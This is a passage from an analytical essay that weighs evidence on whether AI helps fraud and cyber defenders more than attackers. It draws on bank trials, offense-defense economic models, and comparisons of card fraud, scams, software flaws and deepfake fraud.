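The evidence for this premise is the strongest of the five, because it includes randomised trials. Ant's best model cut the chargeback rate by about 38% compared with the system it replaced, with the same number of interventions.

Google claims that its anti-money-laundering tool finds two to four times as many true positives while producing 60% fewer alerts. If so, the share of alerts that are correct rises five- to tenfold. For example, if 100 alerts from the old system included two real cases, 40 alerts from the new one would include four to eight. That would save investigators a lot of work, but Google doesn't report how much money banks stopped or recovered. Banks may also spot money laundering only after the money has moved.

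Sceptics can reply that detecting fraud does not always stop it, because a bank that correctly flags a scam may still have to persuade the victim not to pay. Cybersecurity has the same problem. By June 2026 Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Attackers who find a flaw can still use it until someone installs the fix.

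### Would losses have been far higher without detection?

Supporters of fraud detection argue that even record losses would have been far higher without it, and they are almost certainly right. British banks stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025. Repeated attempts inflate that figure, but if banks had stopped nothing, stolen cards would have been more profitable and thieves would have used more of them.

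However, the reply compares losses with and without detection. To find out whether AI favours defenders, one has to compare losses when both sides have AI with losses when neither does. In the hypothetical table below, AI lets banks cut losses by 40% and lets criminals steal 80% more.

| Annual losses | Criminals without AI | Criminals with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banks without AI | £100m | £180m |
| Banks with AI | £60m | £108m |

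Once criminals have AI, the banks' AI saves £72 million a year, but losses are still £8 million higher than before either side had it. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product had prevented £72 million of fraud, even though AI had made fraud worse overall. If the banks' AI prevents the same share of fraud, AI favours defenders only when it lets criminals steal less than about 67% more.

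Randomised trials at payment firms estimate how much a better model saves (the difference between two rows of the table), but nobody has measured how much AI adds to criminals' takings (the difference between the columns). In the FBI's first count of complaints that mention AI, those complaints made up about 4% of reported losses in 2025, but the count can't be used to determine how much of that money criminals would have stolen without AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a similar problem in computer security, where AI could change the balance between attackers and defenders in ways that are "both significant and ...".

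The answer may also differ between banks and their customers. Banks refund a smaller share of scam losses than of card-fraud losses, so AI could lower total losses and still leave consumers worse off.

### Do attackers catch up?

An economic model gives reasons why a defender's lead might grow or shrink. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), attackers first respond to better defences by spending more, then cut back once the extra effort is no longer profitable. If the defender spends enough, an amount called the "price of deterrence", attackers stop altogether.

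British card fraud appears to have reached the stage at which attackers cut back. Criminals attempted less of it relative to card spending in 2025 than in 2016, and banks stopped a growing share. Scams appear to be at the earlier stage, since BioCatch counted 62% more attempts at nine British institutions in 2025 even though banks had spent more on prevention. Neither comparison proves the model right, because chips and passcodes also made card fraud harder, and BioCatch's count depends on what its software recognises.

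*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents the second model, which uses a ratio, *R*, of the harm that an extra unit of attackers' AI does to the harm that an extra unit of defenders' AI prevents. When *R* is below 1, defenders get more from an extra unit than attackers do. In this model, *R* rises as the defender invests more, because attackers' AI works partly by making the defender's AI less effective, and more investment makes such attacks more rewarding. Defenders' early advantage can therefore shrink.

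Suppose criminals try to steal £100 million from each of two banks, using a trick that makes any detection system miss a tenth of the fraud it would have caught. They steal an extra £3 million from a bank that normally stops 30% of fraud, and an extra £7 million from one that normally stops 70%. The second bank still loses less overall, £37 million compared with £73 million, but criminals have more reason to look for ways to fool its system.

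The history of card fraud shows neither a victory for attackers nor a "decisive advantage" for defenders. After three decades of fraud detection with neural networks, criminals still take a small share of spending on British cards. That share has fallen since 2016, but banks have to keep retraining their models to hold it down. Scam losses were about as high in 2025 as in 2021, and they rose again in early 2026.

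Criminals have had good language models for only a few years, so older trends are weak evidence of how well they will use them. Google reported in early 2024 that attackers still made limited use of AI in computer break-ins, mostly to deceive people. Scammers also make money by deceiving people, so they may be among the first to benefit.

### What makes defence work for card payments

Card issuers have four advantages. They approve every card payment, so they can check each one at a single point. Customers dispute payments they didn't make, which gives issuers labelled examples of fraud. Issuers can refuse suspicious payments and often reverse fraudulent ones later. Banks and shops lose money when detection fails, so they have a reason to improve it.

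| | Stolen cards | Scams | Software attacks | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | Yes | For the payment, not the deception | Rarely | Only when a firm runs the identity check |
| Labels come back | Usually within months | Late, and many victims never report | Quickly for known flaws, slowly for break-ins | Unreliably, because victims may not notice the AI |
| Power to refuse or reverse | Both | Can refuse or delay, but recovery is difficult | Can fix some systems, but can't undo a data theft | Can refuse an account, but recovery is difficult |
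| A firm pays for failure | Yes | In the UK, usually | Often other people pay | Depends on how the criminal gets the money |

Scams show how much the last condition matters. When refunds became compulsory in Britain, the firms that changed their defences most were those that had not been refunding victims. Much of cybersecurity lacks the same incentive. According to Rosenblatt's transcript of the podcast, Schneier said being hacked can be cheaper for a company than protecting itself, because the costs fall on other people.

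Software attacks rarely pass through a single checkpoint, but defenders can sometimes create one. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan recommend putting devices that are hard to update, such as thermostats and industrial controls, behind a strict firewall. They expect defenders to win "eventually, probably", especially where software is easy to fix and test, as with phones and web browsers. Power plants and water systems are much harder to fix and test. Operators often leave them unchanged for years because an update could cause other failures, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* (Council on Foreign Relations).

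Software defenders have an advantage over banks because their repairs last. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and fixed them. A bank that stops a fake van seller today has not made its next customer any harder to fool. Scammers also have an almost endless supply of people to approach, whereas a program may eventually run out of flaws. Software defenders could therefore win in the long run even if banks never do. However, banks' success against card fraud doesn't show that hospitals can keep their old software safe.

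Deepfake fraud, which uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice, can resemble either stolen-card fraud or a scam. Google's 2024 report describes a Canadian couple who lost $21,000 after a caller used an AI-generated voice to pose as their son and claimed to be in trouble for killing a diplomat in a car crash. No firm could have checked that call, and a bank would have seen only genuine customers making a payment.

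A criminal who uses a fake video to open a bank account is easier to stop, because the bank runs the check and can ask for more proof or refuse the account. In the UK, the bank also has a financial reason to be careful, since the bank that receives a scam payment pays half of most refunds. But if it opens the account, it may not discover the fraud until a victim complains.

### A claim that fits the evidence

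The evidence supports a narrower claim than Google's. A better machine-learning model can substantially reduce a firm's fraud losses, compared with the model it replaces, when the firm can check every payment, learn which ones were fraudulent, refuse or reverse them, and bear the cost of its mistakes. Ant's trial supports this over about four months, although criminals who retried elsewhere may have made the reduction look larger than it was. Better detection probably also helped British banks keep card losses roughly level while card spending grew by about 42%.

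It is fair to say that models can identify suspicious scam payments and the accounts receiving them, but the savings depend on whether banks then delay or refuse those payments, or persuade customers not to make them. Researchers still don't know how much AI as a whole adds to what criminals steal, which is the most important number. As *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, the same pattern recognition can detect an attack or help disguise one, so the balance depends on how people use it.

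Any claim that AI favours defenders should also state the period it covers. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, 2026). Ant's trial ended in October 2026, and Ant did not report how many of the criminals it faced were using AI. If firms recorded signs of AI use in confirmed frauds, they could repeat the comparison each year to see whether their models were becoming less effective against AI-assisted fraud.
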